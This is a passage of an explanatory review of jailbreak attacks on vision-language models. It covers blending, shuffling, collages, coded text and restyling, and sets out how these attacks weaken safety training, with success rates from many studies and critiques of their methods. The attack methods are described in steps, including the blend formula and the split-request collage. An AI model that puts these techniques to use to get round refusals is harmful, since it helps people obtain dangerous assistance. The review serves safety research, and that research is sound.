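# Unusual images as a jailbreak mechanism: why collages, shuffling, distracting pictures and style changes weaken the safety training of vision-language models

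## How a vision-language model reads images and learns to refuse

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. A user can attach a photograph, a scanned form or a screenshot, type a question about it, and get a written answer. Many papers call this a "multimodal large language model". Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it would otherwise refuse.

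Some jailbreaks use images to get a model to answer a request it would refuse in plain text. The image can be a blend of two pictures, a picture cut up and rearranged, a collage, or a picture redrawn in another style. Researchers disagree about why these jailbreaks work, and understanding the disagreement requires knowing how a language model takes in an image and how it learns to refuse.

### From pixels to tokens

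Most current vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a language model that writes the answer, and a connecting piece between them, usually called a projector. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes the same design for models that take video and sound. The language model works only on tokens, which for text are words and fragments of words, each represented by a vector of fixed length. The projector converts the encoder's output into the same form.

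Google's Gemma 3, for example, resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). It then cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. An encoder with about 417 million parameters computes a vector for each patch. The encoder combines information across patches, so each vector reflects the patch's surroundings as well as its own pixels. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model then averages neighbouring vectors to reduce the grid to 16 by 16, and a linear projection (one matrix multiplication) brings each of the 256 resulting vectors to the width of the language model's own vectors. That width is 2,560 numbers in the four-billion-parameter version (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

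Each image token therefore represents a block of 56 by 56 pixels. Nine photographs pasted into one three-by-three collage get about 28 tokens each, while a photograph sent alone gets 256. Gemma 3 has an optional cropping step for large or oblong images that reduces this difference. Other models use more tokens for larger images. Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepts images at varying resolutions and merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Image tokens often far outnumber the words of the question, sometimes by 20 to 1, according to *AdaptVision* (2025).

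The projector can be much smaller than the models it connects. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a 50-million-parameter projector that links a 400-million-parameter encoder to a 743-billion-parameter language model, whose weights stay fixed throughout training. A language model trained only on text can therefore process images without any change to its weights, as long as the encoder and projector turn the images into vectors it can use.

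From there, the language model treats image tokens much as it treats words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in the Qwen 2.5 models as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token". The language model is a stack of layers, 34 in the Gemma model just described. Each layer updates every token's vector, called its hidden state, with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. This operation is called attention, and in the standard design picture and text mix only through it. Language models normally use causal attention, which lets a token draw only on tokens that come before it. If the image precedes the question, the words of the question can therefore draw on the image, but not the reverse.

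Vision-language models differ in how they process images. In *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026) argue that image patches have no natural left-to-right order, so a causal rule arbitrarily keeps early patches from drawing on later ones. Their model, like Gemma 3, lets all image tokens attend to one another. They also describe older designs that mix image information into the text before the language model starts, and newer ones that have no separate image encoder.

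Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, traced how safety-relevant information moves through three such models. They built pairs of inputs in which changing a single word or one small region of the image makes a safe combination unsafe. In one pair, a traffic light turns red while the user asks about crossing. They then copied hidden states from the safe version into the run of the unsafe version, one layer at a time, to find the layer and position where the model's verdict changed. In early layers, the decisive information was in the tokens of the edited region. In middle layers, it had moved to the text after the image, and from a certain layer on it was in the final token, from which the model produces its answer. The three models judged 78 unsafe images to be safe. In 61 of those cases, the same model correctly answered a direct question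 about the dangerous detail, so the information had passed through the encoder but failed to reach the verdict. The models were giving yes-or-no safety judgements about everyday scenes, not responding to harmful requests, so the result applies to jailbreaks only by analogy.

### Pre-training and safety training

A model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of material. Google trained the largest Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion tokens of text and images. Qwen3-VL's developers started from a finished language model and first trained only the projector, on 67 billion tokens. They then trained all parts together on about 2.1 trillion more, including captioned pictures, web pages with images among the text, scanned documents and screenshots. This kind of training exposes a model to many different visual layouts.

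Refusal comes later. After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then adjust it further with comparisons between answers or with rewards. Safety training is the part of this stage that teaches refusal. In its simplest form, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out, developers mix harmful requests paired with refusals into a larger set of ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. For each request x and target answer y, the model adjusts its parameters to lower the loss

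−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the target answer in turn. The formula has no term for harm. Refusal enters only through the examples, and where the examples stop, the developer is relying on the model to extend the pattern by itself.

Safety examples are a small part of the training data. Most developers do not publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its text models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one example of the proportions. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Of the 2,268,468 fine-tuning examples for the seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, 89,642 (about 4 percent) concern safety, and some of those teach the model to answer harmless requests that sound alarming. Safety makes up about 6 percent of the 200,000 prompts in the comparison stage. The reinforcement-learning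 data that follow cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

Developers have reasons to keep the share of safety data small. A small share is often enough for ordinary harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which training data with about 5 percent refusals often produced safe answers to about 95 percent of toxic prompts. Too much safety data also causes over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless requests.

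Most of the safety training examples are text because the language model has usually had its safety training before an image encoder is attached. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that methods for making vision-language models safe mostly try to carry that training over to images, and that safety data is in short supply. Visual examples take more work to produce because someone has to judge the picture, the request and the two together. *WildGuard* (2024), a widely reused text collection, has 86,759 training items, while VLGuard has 2,000 training images and about 3,000 pairs of requests and answers. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) presented VLGuard as the first public safety dataset for vision-language models. Newer models also use visual safety data. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) lists VLGuard and a set of hateful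 memes alongside WildGuard.

Adding vision can also weaken a language model's existing tendency to refuse unsafe requests. Zong and colleagues compared LLaVA-v1.5, an early open vision-language model, with Vicuna, the language model inside it. They gave both the same unsafe questions as plain text. The seven-billion-parameter Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5 percent of them, and LLaVA failed to refuse 26.5 percent. The visual training data contained some harmful material, but removing what they found lowered LLaVA's figure only to 22.5 percent. These models are old, but the comparison still matters for any study of image jailbreaks, because a vision-language model may refuse less than its text-only ancestor for reasons unrelated to the image it is given.

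Vision-language models still refuse based more on the text of a request than on the image. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models on combinations of harmful and harmless text and images. Five of the ten refused more than 90 percent of directly harmful requests, whatever image came with them. When the image was harmful and the question harmless, nine of the ten refused less than 26 percent of the time. Some of this is appropriate, since a harmless question about a harmful image may deserve an answer, but the pattern is consistent with models having learned to refuse mainly from text.

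### Distribution shift and mismatched generalization

Suppose someone trains an image classifier to tell cats from dogs using only photographs taken in daylight. It does well on new daylight photographs but makes mistakes on pencil drawings, which lack the colours and textures it relied on. A difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use is called a distribution shift, and the drawings are out-of-distribution inputs. Two features of this example also apply to vision-language models. First, the classifier still outputs "cat" or "dog" for every drawing, often with high confidence, so its owner can't tell from the answer that the input was unusual. Second, the drawings are out-of-distribution only relative to this training set, and wouldn't be for a classifier that had also been trained on drawings.

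A language model learns its abilities from a vast pre-training set and its refusals from a small safety-training set, so an input can be covered by the first but not the second. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalization and uses it to explain text jailbreaks. The model understands the request but has no trained tendency to refuse it. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Under one Base64 attack, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34 percent of 32 harmful requests and Claude v1.3 to 38 percent, compared with 3 percent and none for the same requests in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, could not decode the text, so it gave on-topic answers to only 3 percent of the encoded requests, and 91 percent of its replies were neither refusals nor relevant answers.

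The same authors proposed another cause of failure, competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If a prompt tells the model to open its reply eagerly, a refusal would have to follow words that almost never precede one. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22 percent of the requests under such an instruction. When the instruction specified a neutral greeting instead, the rate fell close to the 3 percent measured with no attack.

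The two causes call for different remedies. A gap in coverage should shrink if developers extend safety training to the missing kinds of input. Wei and colleagues doubted that more data or larger models would resolve a conflict of objectives, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards. In practice, researchers do not always classify attacks the same way. Wei and colleagues counted "distractor" prompts, which bury a harmful request among unrelated ones, as mismatched generalization, but *From LLMs to MLLMs* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024), a survey that extends the scheme to images, counts distraction as competing objectives. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and said that the reasons for these failures were insufficiently understood. According to *Generalization Limits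 of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), safety training on limited data tends to overfit to the patterns in those data, which is another reason to expect gaps in coverage.

Mismatched generalization is hard to test. To show that an image is out-of-distribution for the safety training, a researcher would need to know what that training contained, and the makers of the leading models keep this secret. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that with closed models they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. It is circular to conclude that an input was out-of-distribution because the jailbreak worked, and then to say the jailbreak worked because the input was out-of-distribution. Researchers therefore need a way to measure how much an input differs from the safety training data that does not depend on whether the attack succeeded, and they use several stand-ins.

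One stand-in is the model's uncertainty, meaning how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. An unfamiliar input may raise it, but so may a familiar question that is difficult, and the cat-and-dog classifier shows that a model can be confident on unfamiliar inputs. Another is the distance between embeddings. The researcher runs the original and altered images through an encoder and measures how far apart the resulting vectors are. This shows that the alteration changed the image as the encoder represents it, but not that the altered image is far from the training data. The stand-in closest to the definition is the distance to a presumed safety dataset. The researcher assumes that the secret data resemble a public collection, such as VLGuard, and measures how far the altered images are from that collection. If the assumption is wrong, the measurement may not reflect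 the distance to the real safety data.

### Which changes to an image count

A person can see and describe the image changes discussed here. Blending lays one picture over another, with parts of both still visible. Shuffling cuts a picture into pieces and rearranges them. A collage puts several pictures into one frame. Restyling changes a picture's look but keeps what it depicts, for example by turning a photograph into a painting or a cartoon. Security researchers call these black-box attacks because an attacker can apply them and observe the replies without access to the model's internals.

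Adversarial pixel noise, a better-known threat, works differently. The attacker uses a model's weights to compute a gradient, which gives the small change to each pixel that would make a harmful answer more likely. Repeating this step many times produces an image that may look unaltered to a person but still gets past the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues also classify such noise as mismatched generalization, which shows how broad the label is. A successful noise attack is weak evidence that safety training covers too few kinds of input, because the attacker searches directly for a failure and will tend to find one even in a network with broad safety training. A plain change of style that weakens refusals without such a search is stronger evidence of a gap in the training. The distinction is less clear when an attacker makes hundreds of shuffled versions of an image and keeps the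 one that worked.

### Attack success rate and judge models

Nearly every study of jailbreaks reports an attack success rate, which is the number of harmful requests that got an answer judged harmful, divided by the number tried. The rate depends on who or what judges the answers. Wei and colleagues labelled answers by hand. Zong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of standard refusals, and checked the results with a trained classifier. Most studies now use a judge model, a second model that labels each answer as harmful, harmless or refused. *SafeThinker* (2026), for instance, defines the rate as the share of responses that a DeepSeek model classifies as harmful.

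The scoring method matters a good deal for altered images. A model that cannot make out a shuffled picture may reply with a bland description of something else. Phrase matching counts that reply as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it gives no harmful help. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) therefore uses a judge with a scoring rubric and checks it against human labels, because the success rate depends on distinguishing refusals, partial compliance and fully harmful answers. The rate also depends on how many attacks are tried on each request. The best single attack that Wei and colleagues tried on Claude v1.3 succeeded on 84 percent of their 32 requests, but at least one of 28 attacks worked on every request.

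An attack success rate also doesn't measure how the model treats harmless requests. Zong and colleagues compared LLaVA with Vicuna on unsafe questions from a test that also includes harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo. LLaVA answered 17 percentage points more of the unsafe questions than Vicuna did. Its rate on the harmless ones was higher by almost exactly as much, at 91 percent compared with 74. Together, these figures suggest that the model's refusal threshold had moved, making it more willing to answer everything, whereas the attack success rate alone would suggest that it had become worse at recognising harm.

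There are four competing explanations for why unusual images weaken safety training. The training may cover too few kinds of input, so the model can understand a blended or shuffled image without having learned to refuse harmful requests that use one. Extra pictures may draw the model's attention away from the harmful part of the request. A picture's meaning may matter more than its look, in which case a change of style would have little effect unless it also changed what the model takes the picture to show. Or adding any image, whatever it shows, may shift the point at which the model refuses.

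## Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training

The coverage explanation applies mismatched generalization to pictures. On this account, an attacker can alter a harmful picture enough to take it outside the range of the safety examples, but little enough that the model can still read it using what it learned in pre-training.

Two papers argue for this view. In *Playing the Fool*, Jeong, Bae and colleagues (2025) accept that training on human feedback has made the leading models good at refusing openly harmful inputs. They claim that this success does not extend to inputs outside the training data, so even an ordinary image-editing operation can get past the safety training. In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue that models can still understand scrambled inputs but fail to treat them safely,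 which makes their skill at reading disordered material a weakness.

The explanation is attractive even before any experiment because it covers attacks as different as blending two photographs, shuffling the words of a sentence and writing in a letter code. Safety training probably included none of these. The explanation also fits the Base64 results, where the model too weak to decode the requests produced little harmful content.

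The two papers differ somewhat on how well the model understands altered inputs. Jeong and colleagues suggest that these inputs may be new relative to all of the model's training, which leaves it uncertain whether the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues think the model understands the altered request well. Only the second explanation fits the original meaning of mismatched generalization. If pre-training did not cover the picture either, the model may simply be failing to recognize what it shows.

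### Blended pictures

Jeong and colleagues worked mainly with blends. To blend two pictures of the same size, a program takes a weighted average at every pixel:

blended = α · A + (1 − α) · H,

where H is the harmful picture, A is an unrelated picture, such as one of an apple, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the result is the harmful picture, and at α = 1 it is the unrelated one.

The requests came from AdvBench-M, which groups harmful requests by category and supplies matching pictures. For each category, the researchers used around 30 requests and a single harmful picture. The text referred to the harmful object only as what the picture showed, so the model had to identify it from the image. OpenAI's GPT-4V gave harmful answers to none of the requests about bombs and explosives with the unaltered picture, but to 63 percent with blended pictures. In the hacking category, the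 rate rose from 5 to 74 percent. Rates changed much less in other categories. With blending, they were 23 percent for drugs, 10 percent for social violence and 4 percent for requests about killing someone.

For every request, the researchers made 45 blends and had a judge model score each answer for harmfulness from 0 to 10. They then passed only the most harmful answer to a second judge model, which labelled it safe or unsafe, so these figures do not give the chance that any one blended picture works. For the unaltered picture, there was no such set of answers to choose from. The two judges' results also rank the categories differently, since the hacking answers had a higher success rate than the bomb answers but a lower average harmfulness score (4.0 against 7.1).

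To link the effect to unfamiliarity, the researchers measured GPT-4V's uncertainty by asking the model itself. In a single prompt, they asked it to rate how malicious the picture and request were, and then how unsure it was of that rating, both from 0 to 10. In the bombs category, the unaltered inputs averaged 9.8 for maliciousness and 1.2 for uncertainty. Blending with a photograph lowered the maliciousness average to 6.7 and raised the uncertainty average to 7.1.

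The model's reported uncertainty is a weak measure of how far an input is from the safety training data. It may not match the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, and it concerns the intent behind the request, not how familiar the picture is. Some of the uncertainty may also be reasonable, since a person who received a picture of a bomb with an apple showing through it might be less sure what the sender wanted.

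A comparison within the same experiment casts doubt on the idea that uncertainty about intent disables refusal. Jeong and colleagues also tried simple distortions, such as added noise, rotation and shearing. These lowered the maliciousness rating to 6.7, the same as blending did, and raised uncertainty to 5.4. If the idea were right, the distorted pictures should have had a success rate much closer to that of the blended ones, but they did only slightly better than unaltered pictures. The researchers suggest that GPT-4V's safety training covered basic distortions but not blends. That may be true, but the argument is circular because they inferred the coverage from the success rate it is meant to explain.

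The blending test also changed both the picture and the request, which the researchers reworded to ask about the two objects in the blend. When the second object was harmless, so was half of the task, and this could affect the model's answer however familiar the picture looked. When the second object was another weapon, GPT-4V tended to refuse to help with either one. A blend of two weapons looks as odd as a blend of a weapon and a mug, so an odd appearance was not enough by itself to make the model comply.

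Some evidence comes from inside a model, LLaVA, whose weights are public. The researchers ran original and blended pictures through its image encoder and plotted the resulting vectors. The blends lay clearly apart from the cluster of harmful pictures. However, the plot does not include any safety dataset for comparison, and the 63 percent figure came from a different model.

Blending also worked on models newer than GPT-4V. On requests about physical harm from another collection, MM-SafetyBench, it raised the success rate from 16 to 74 percent for GPT-4o and from 6 to 52 percent for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The researchers also read a sample of the answers to blended pictures from this test and agreed with the judge model 94 percent of the time. Safety training is unlikely to have included generated pictures of bombs in unusual styles either, yet without blending, those pictures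 got harmful answers from GPT-4V to only 3 percent of requests in three styles and 23 percent in a fourth.

### Shuffled words and image blocks

Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests from the illegal-activity category of MM-SafetyBench, each with a matching picture. They either shuffled all the words of the request or cut the picture into a few blocks and rearranged the blocks. ChatGPT-3.5 scored each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful, and a full answer to the original request).

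Shuffling the words raised the mean score from 2.48 to 3.32 on LLaVA-NEXT and from 1.65 to 3.38 on InternVL-2, two open models. Shuffling the image blocks raised it by 1.21 on LLaVA-NEXT, 0.84 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.62 on GPT-4o and 0.52 on InternVL-2. For the shuffled text, however, the researchers made three random shuffles and reported the highest score. A model's answers vary between tries, so the best of three would score above a single try even if shuffling had no effect. The rise from 1.65 to 3.38 is probably too large to come from that alone. The image test used the same metric, so an increase of half a point there is less certain to come from shuffling.

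In another of their experiments, one random shuffle of both words and picture, with no second try, raised GPT-4o's attack success rate on illegal-activity requests from 13.40 to 28.87 percent. The paper's full method reached 80.41 percent by allowing up to ten tries and having a judge model choose among them, so more than three-quarters of the total increase depended on repetition. With the same number of tries allowed, shuffling only the words reached 67.01 percent and shuffling only the picture reached 35.05 percent. Most of the effect therefore came from the text, so the experiment is weaker evidence about unusual images than its headline figures suggest.

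Zhao and colleagues compared shuffling with other changes to the picture, including masking parts of it, turning it grey, flipping it and blurring it. All of these raised the harm score, but none raised it as much as shuffling did. The researchers propose that some changes destroy too much of the meaning for the model to answer usefully, while others are too slight to get past the safety training. This fits the coverage explanation, under which harmful answers should first rise and then fall as an alteration grows stronger. But the researchers did not separately measure how well the models understood each kind of altered picture, so a weak result for blurring could mean that it damaged the picture too much or too little, and their proposal is consistent with either.

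Their evidence that the models understood the shuffled requests is mostly indirect. They cite earlier work in which language models and vision-language models handled shuffled inputs on other tasks, such as matching pictures to captions. A high harm score is also evidence of understanding, because the judge compared each answer with the original question, and a model that had misunderstood the request would be unlikely to answer that question fully. When an attack failed, however, the score doesn't show whether the model understood the request, and there was no equivalent test on harmless requests.

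Zhao and colleagues also compared InternVL-2's hidden states for original and shuffled harmful inputs at every layer. They reduced each state to two numbers with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The two groups overlapped in early layers and separated in deeper ones. The researchers interpret this as the internal side of the inconsistency, with the model reacting differently to shuffled requests as processing goes on. The plots are compatible with that interpretation, but they would look the same if the model had only detected that the words were out of order. A stronger test would add shuffled harmless inputs and check whether the shuffled harmful ones had moved towards the region where the model answers.

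One of their targets was a model fine-tuned on VLGuard, the visual safety dataset, so its developers had tried to extend refusals to images. On the ordinary MM-SafetyBench attacks, it gave harmful answers to 9.52 percent of requests, compared with 43.99 percent for LLaVA-NEXT. With shuffling and up to ten tries, the rates rose to 40.77 percent for the VLGuard model and 62.68 percent for LLaVA-NEXT. The VLGuard model's smaller advantage on shuffled inputs suggests that safety training on ordinary pictures carries over only partly to disordered ones. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the safety data.

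GPT-4V dates from 2023, and the versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Zhao and colleagues tested date from May and June 2024. Developers have since replaced all of these models several times, so the success rates should not be taken as estimates for current models.

### A controlled test with coded text

According to the coverage explanation, general ability survives an alteration but refusal does not. Jeong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues mainly measured refusal. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) measured both under the same alteration, in models that take only text.

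The researchers used a code that replaces each letter with another according to a fixed table. Anyone with the table can reverse the code, so no information is lost, but the coded text looks unlike ordinary writing. They chose the code before testing and used it for every request, so they could not pick the version that happened to get the most harmful answers. Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, could not read the code at first. It scored zero on coded test questions and gave no harmful answers to coded requests.

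The researchers then fine-tuned the model on coded examples until it could work in the code. They tested it separately on plain and coded inputs, measuring its usefulness on questions from standard tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, and how often it failed to refuse harmful requests. They decoded the answers before scoring them, and counted a failure only when two judge models both rated the answer at least 3 out of 5 for harm.

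One set of runs used only harmless training examples. Llama3-8B's scores on the three usefulness tests then differed by at most 3 percentage points between plain and coded questions, and Gemma-7B's by less than 4. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Llama3-8B's failure rate rose from 4.7 percent in plain text to 46.0 percent in code, and Gemma-7B's from 9.7 to 48.0 percent. The models had learned to read and write the code from harmless examples, but their refusals mostly did not carry over to coded requests.

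The paper's main experiments show larger gaps but are harder to interpret, because one training example in ten was a coded harmful request with a harmful answer. HarmBench failures rose from 14 to 66 percent for Llama3-8B and from 11 to 56 percent for Gemma-7B. Part of that increase must come from training the models on the behavior the test measures, so the runs with harmless data are better evidence about what safety training covers.

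Tests of knowledge and mathematics differ from harmful requests in more than harm, so Li and colleagues tried to remove the other differences. They rewrote 100 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench as harmless ones with the same form and length. For example, a request for an article on trafficking endangered species became a request for one on protecting them. When the requests were written in code, success on the harmless versions fell by 0.7 to 4.4 points across four models from the main experiments, while safety failures on the harmful originals rose by 51 to 64 points. Two larger models showed the same pattern. Their usefulness changed by no more than four points, but their AdvBench failures rose from 11 to 67 percent for Gemma-4-31B and from 2 to 63 percent for Llama3-70B.

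There were exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly all its mathematical ability when the questions were in code. Mistral-7B already failed on 80 percent of plain harmful requests, so it had little room to get worse.

The most informative experiment tested a remedy by training Llama3-8B on the same extra refusal examples, either in plain English or in the code, and keeping the rest of the procedure unchanged. The plain English examples should help if fine-tuning had weakened refusals generally, but only the coded examples should help if refusals failed because safety training had never covered the code.

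| Training of Llama3-8B | Failures, plain requests | Failures, coded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless coded examples only | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| With refusals in plain text | 1.7% | 38.3% |
| With the same refusals in code | 1.0% | 8.3% |

Usefulness stayed about the same in all three cases. The coverage explanation requires this kind of evidence, which studies of attacks alone cannot provide. Adding the missing coverage shows what was missing, without guessing what a company's secret data contained. The low rate on plain requests also rules out general damage to refusal as the main cause.

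Other results fit the same account. When the researchers trained Llama3-8B to write out every coded request in plain English before answering, its AdvBench failure rate dropped from 40.3 to 14.3 percent, perhaps because the familiar wording triggered the refusals it had already learned. When they randomly deleted letters from the coded text, usefulness and harmful answers both declined, and harmful answers fell below 1 percent when the most letters were deleted. This is the falling half of the curve that Zhao and colleagues proposed but did not measure. Inserting extra letters was an exception, because it ruined the scores on the standard tests but left harmful answers at 36 percent or more. In a sample of the outputs, the researchers found that the model could still understand the gist of many requests, including harmless ones, but could no longer answer exact questions.

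They then looked for where refusal breaks down inside the model. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's hidden states to tell harmful plain-text requests from harmless ones, then applied the probes unchanged to coded requests. They scored the probes by area under the curve, which is 50 percent for guessing and 100 percent for perfect separation. In layers 16 to 20, the probes scored about 99 percent on plain text and about 80 percent on coded requests. In the first eight layers, the probes did no better than chance on coded requests. The hidden states therefore contained information about harm in coded requests, but it appeared late and was less distinct.

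To check that this mattered, Li and colleagues copied internal activity from the model's run on the plain version of a harmful request into its run on the coded version. Failures fell from 52 to 2 percent in the model trained on harmless examples, and from 68 to 8 percent in the one also trained on harmful examples. Coded requests seem to activate the model's existing refusal mechanism too weakly to trigger a refusal. Because the copied activity came from a request the model would have refused anyway, the experiment shows that the mechanism still works, but not exactly why coded requests fail to trigger it.

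Models do not usually encounter a new format through fine-tuning, and the effect was smaller when the researchers instead taught the code to commercial models through examples in the prompt. With only harmless examples, failures rose from 1 to 11 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 28 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. Two later Claude versions returned empty refusals to everything written in the code. With some harmful examples, GPT-5.3 Instant gave a harmful coded answer to 1 percent of requests and usually refused in plain English. Companies can run filters outside the model, so these results do not show whether the models themselves have become better at refusing.

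### From coded text to altered pictures

Li and colleagues used no images and limit their conclusions to controlled codes of this kind. Whether the result applies to pictures depends on how similar the two cases are.

Attaching an image encoder to a finished language model resembles fine-tuning on harmless coded text in one respect. Developers teach the model to work with a new kind of input, mostly using harmless questions with helpful answers. The drop in refusals that Zong and colleagues measured between Vicuna and LLaVA could be partly the same effect. However, they also saw the drop on plain text, whereas models in the coded-text experiments kept refusing harmful plain-text requests. The VLGuard result also fits the comparison, since ordinary visual safety data protected less well against shuffled pictures.

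The alterations differ in how easily the original can be recovered. Text in a letter code can be decoded exactly by anyone who knows the table. When two pictures are blended, nobody can recover the first without knowing the second. Shuffling image blocks keeps every pixel, but the model has to work out the original order, and objects that cross a cut are split. An altered picture can therefore get past a refusal because the model cannot tell what it shows, which is much less likely with a code the model has learned well. Researchers need to check what the model recognized to distinguish this failure from a gap in safety training.

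A second difference is that the models learned the code during the experiment, from training examples in which coded questions nearly always got an answer. They may have learned to answer anything written in code. Nobody fine-tunes a commercial model on thousands of harmless blended photographs before attacking it, so any weakness to such images must come from how its general training extends to new pictures. The text study therefore shows that a gap in coverage can cause failures of this size, but it does not establish that such a gap causes the failures on blended and shuffled images.

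### What the explanation predicts

If missing coverage is the cause, an alteration should weaken refusal much more than it weakens performance on matched harmless requests. The attack should stop working once the alteration makes the picture unreadable to the model. Adding examples of refusals with altered pictures to the safety training should restore refusal for that alteration, and adding the same number with ordinary pictures should help much less. The effect should also depend on how much the picture differs from the safety data, so a picture that looks bizarre to a person should not help an attacker if the safety training included many like it.

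In newer models, harmful requests do not always succeed more often as images, which complicates the simple explanation that models learn to refuse mostly from text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, gave 16 models the same harmful instructions either as typed text or as a picture of the text, with everything else matched. Typed instructions succeeded 50.70 percent of the time and pictured ones 40.59 percent. Some models misread the pictures, but excluding the misunderstood cases changed the figures only to 50.89 and 42.34 percent. The size of the difference ranged from under 1 point to about 50, depending on the model.

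A supporter of the coverage explanation could reply that pictures of text have been a known way to attack these models since 2023, so developers have had time to include them in safety training, and that a picture of a typed sentence is not a very unusual input anyway. This reply is plausible, but it also shows how easily the explanation can be adjusted to fit an unfavorable result when the training data are secret. The result does rule out the idea that current safety training does not extend to images at all.

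The same benchmark included images of pure noise, which are unlike ordinary photographs. Attaching one to a harmful request raised the success rate by 0.76 points. This is a poor test of coverage, because the harmful request stayed in ordinary text, where safety training could still apply. But the small increase is evidence against the broader claim that any strange image can stop a model from refusing. Average success across the benchmark was 2.17 percent for GPT-5 and 8.96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, far below most of the open models.

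*PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) found higher success rates on more recent commercial models, using purpose-built attacks. One attack, which draws the harmful request as a flowchart, succeeded on 71.36 percent of tries against GPT-5.5, 67.45 percent against Claude Opus 4.8 and 37.00 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper concludes that safety training remains weak for harmful text inside images. Its results do not contradict the matched comparison in *MMJailBench*, which changed only the form of the instruction, because the *PHANTOM* attacks combine text in images with other devices. The judge model in *PHANTOM* also counts harmful material within long, otherwise cautious answers, which raises the rates for models that rarely refuse outright.

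One of their results looks as if a gap in safety training had been filled. Another attack that hides the request as text in a picture succeeded 56.19 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 but only 2.82 percent against Opus 4.7, the next version. The flowchart attack's success rate fell only from 70.82 to 63.45 percent. If new safety examples caused the larger drop, their effect did not spread to a closely related kind of picture. However, a filter aimed at the first attack would produce the same pattern, and the Claude models returned more empty responses than their competitors, which would be consistent with filtering.

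Researchers have done little testing of blending and shuffling on models of this generation. Gallivanone and colleagues tried the blending attack only in a preliminary comparison, with 50 samples on one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and did not select it for their dataset. It is therefore largely unknown whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 still refuses less often when a harmful picture is blended.

Researchers could test the coverage explanation by repeating Li and colleagues' refusal test with pictures. They would take an open vision-language model and choose one alteration in advance. They would train one copy on refusals with ordinary harmful pictures and another on the same refusals with altered ones, then test both on new altered pictures, harmful and harmless. The coverage explanation would hold up if only the second copy recovered its refusals and still answered the harmless requests. It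 would be seriously weakened if both copies kept failing while demonstrably recognising what the pictures showed, or if training on ordinary pictures worked just as well. If the second copy refused every altered picture, including harmless ones, it would have learned to refuse the alteration itself, and the researchers would still not know whether it could recognise harm in a blended or shuffled picture.

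## Extra pictures distract the model

Some attacks leave the harmful material readable and surround it with unrelated pictures, whereas blending and shuffling alter the harmful picture itself. In *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain the success of one such distraction attack with their Distraction Hypothesis. They propose that complex and varied pictures give the model more varied tokens to process, and that this extra load weakens its defences.

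The researchers had a language model split a harmful request into parts, turned each part into an image of text, and put these images beside unrelated photographs in one large collage. They then told the target model which panels to deal with, using a typed message that contained nothing openly harmful.

Yang and colleagues started from an idea close to the coverage explanation: safety training mostly uses simple pictures, so it doesn't cover complicated ones. The Distraction Hypothesis adds a claim about how the model processes pictures, and this leads to different predictions. If distraction is the cause, an unfamiliar picture that is easy to ignore should not weaken refusals, but a collage that is hard to process should weaken them even in a model whose safety training included collages.

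### Splitting the request and adding pictures

The main tests covered four commercial models from 2023 and 2024. Averaged over six rounds, the collage got harmful answers to between 42 and 64 percent of requests, depending on the model. The collage combines several changes, and these totals don't show which ones caused the harmful answers, so the researchers tested different versions on GPT-4o. Each version used the same 750 harmful requests, 150 each about violence, finance, privacy, self-harm and animals, with one try per request. A judge model labelled the answers.

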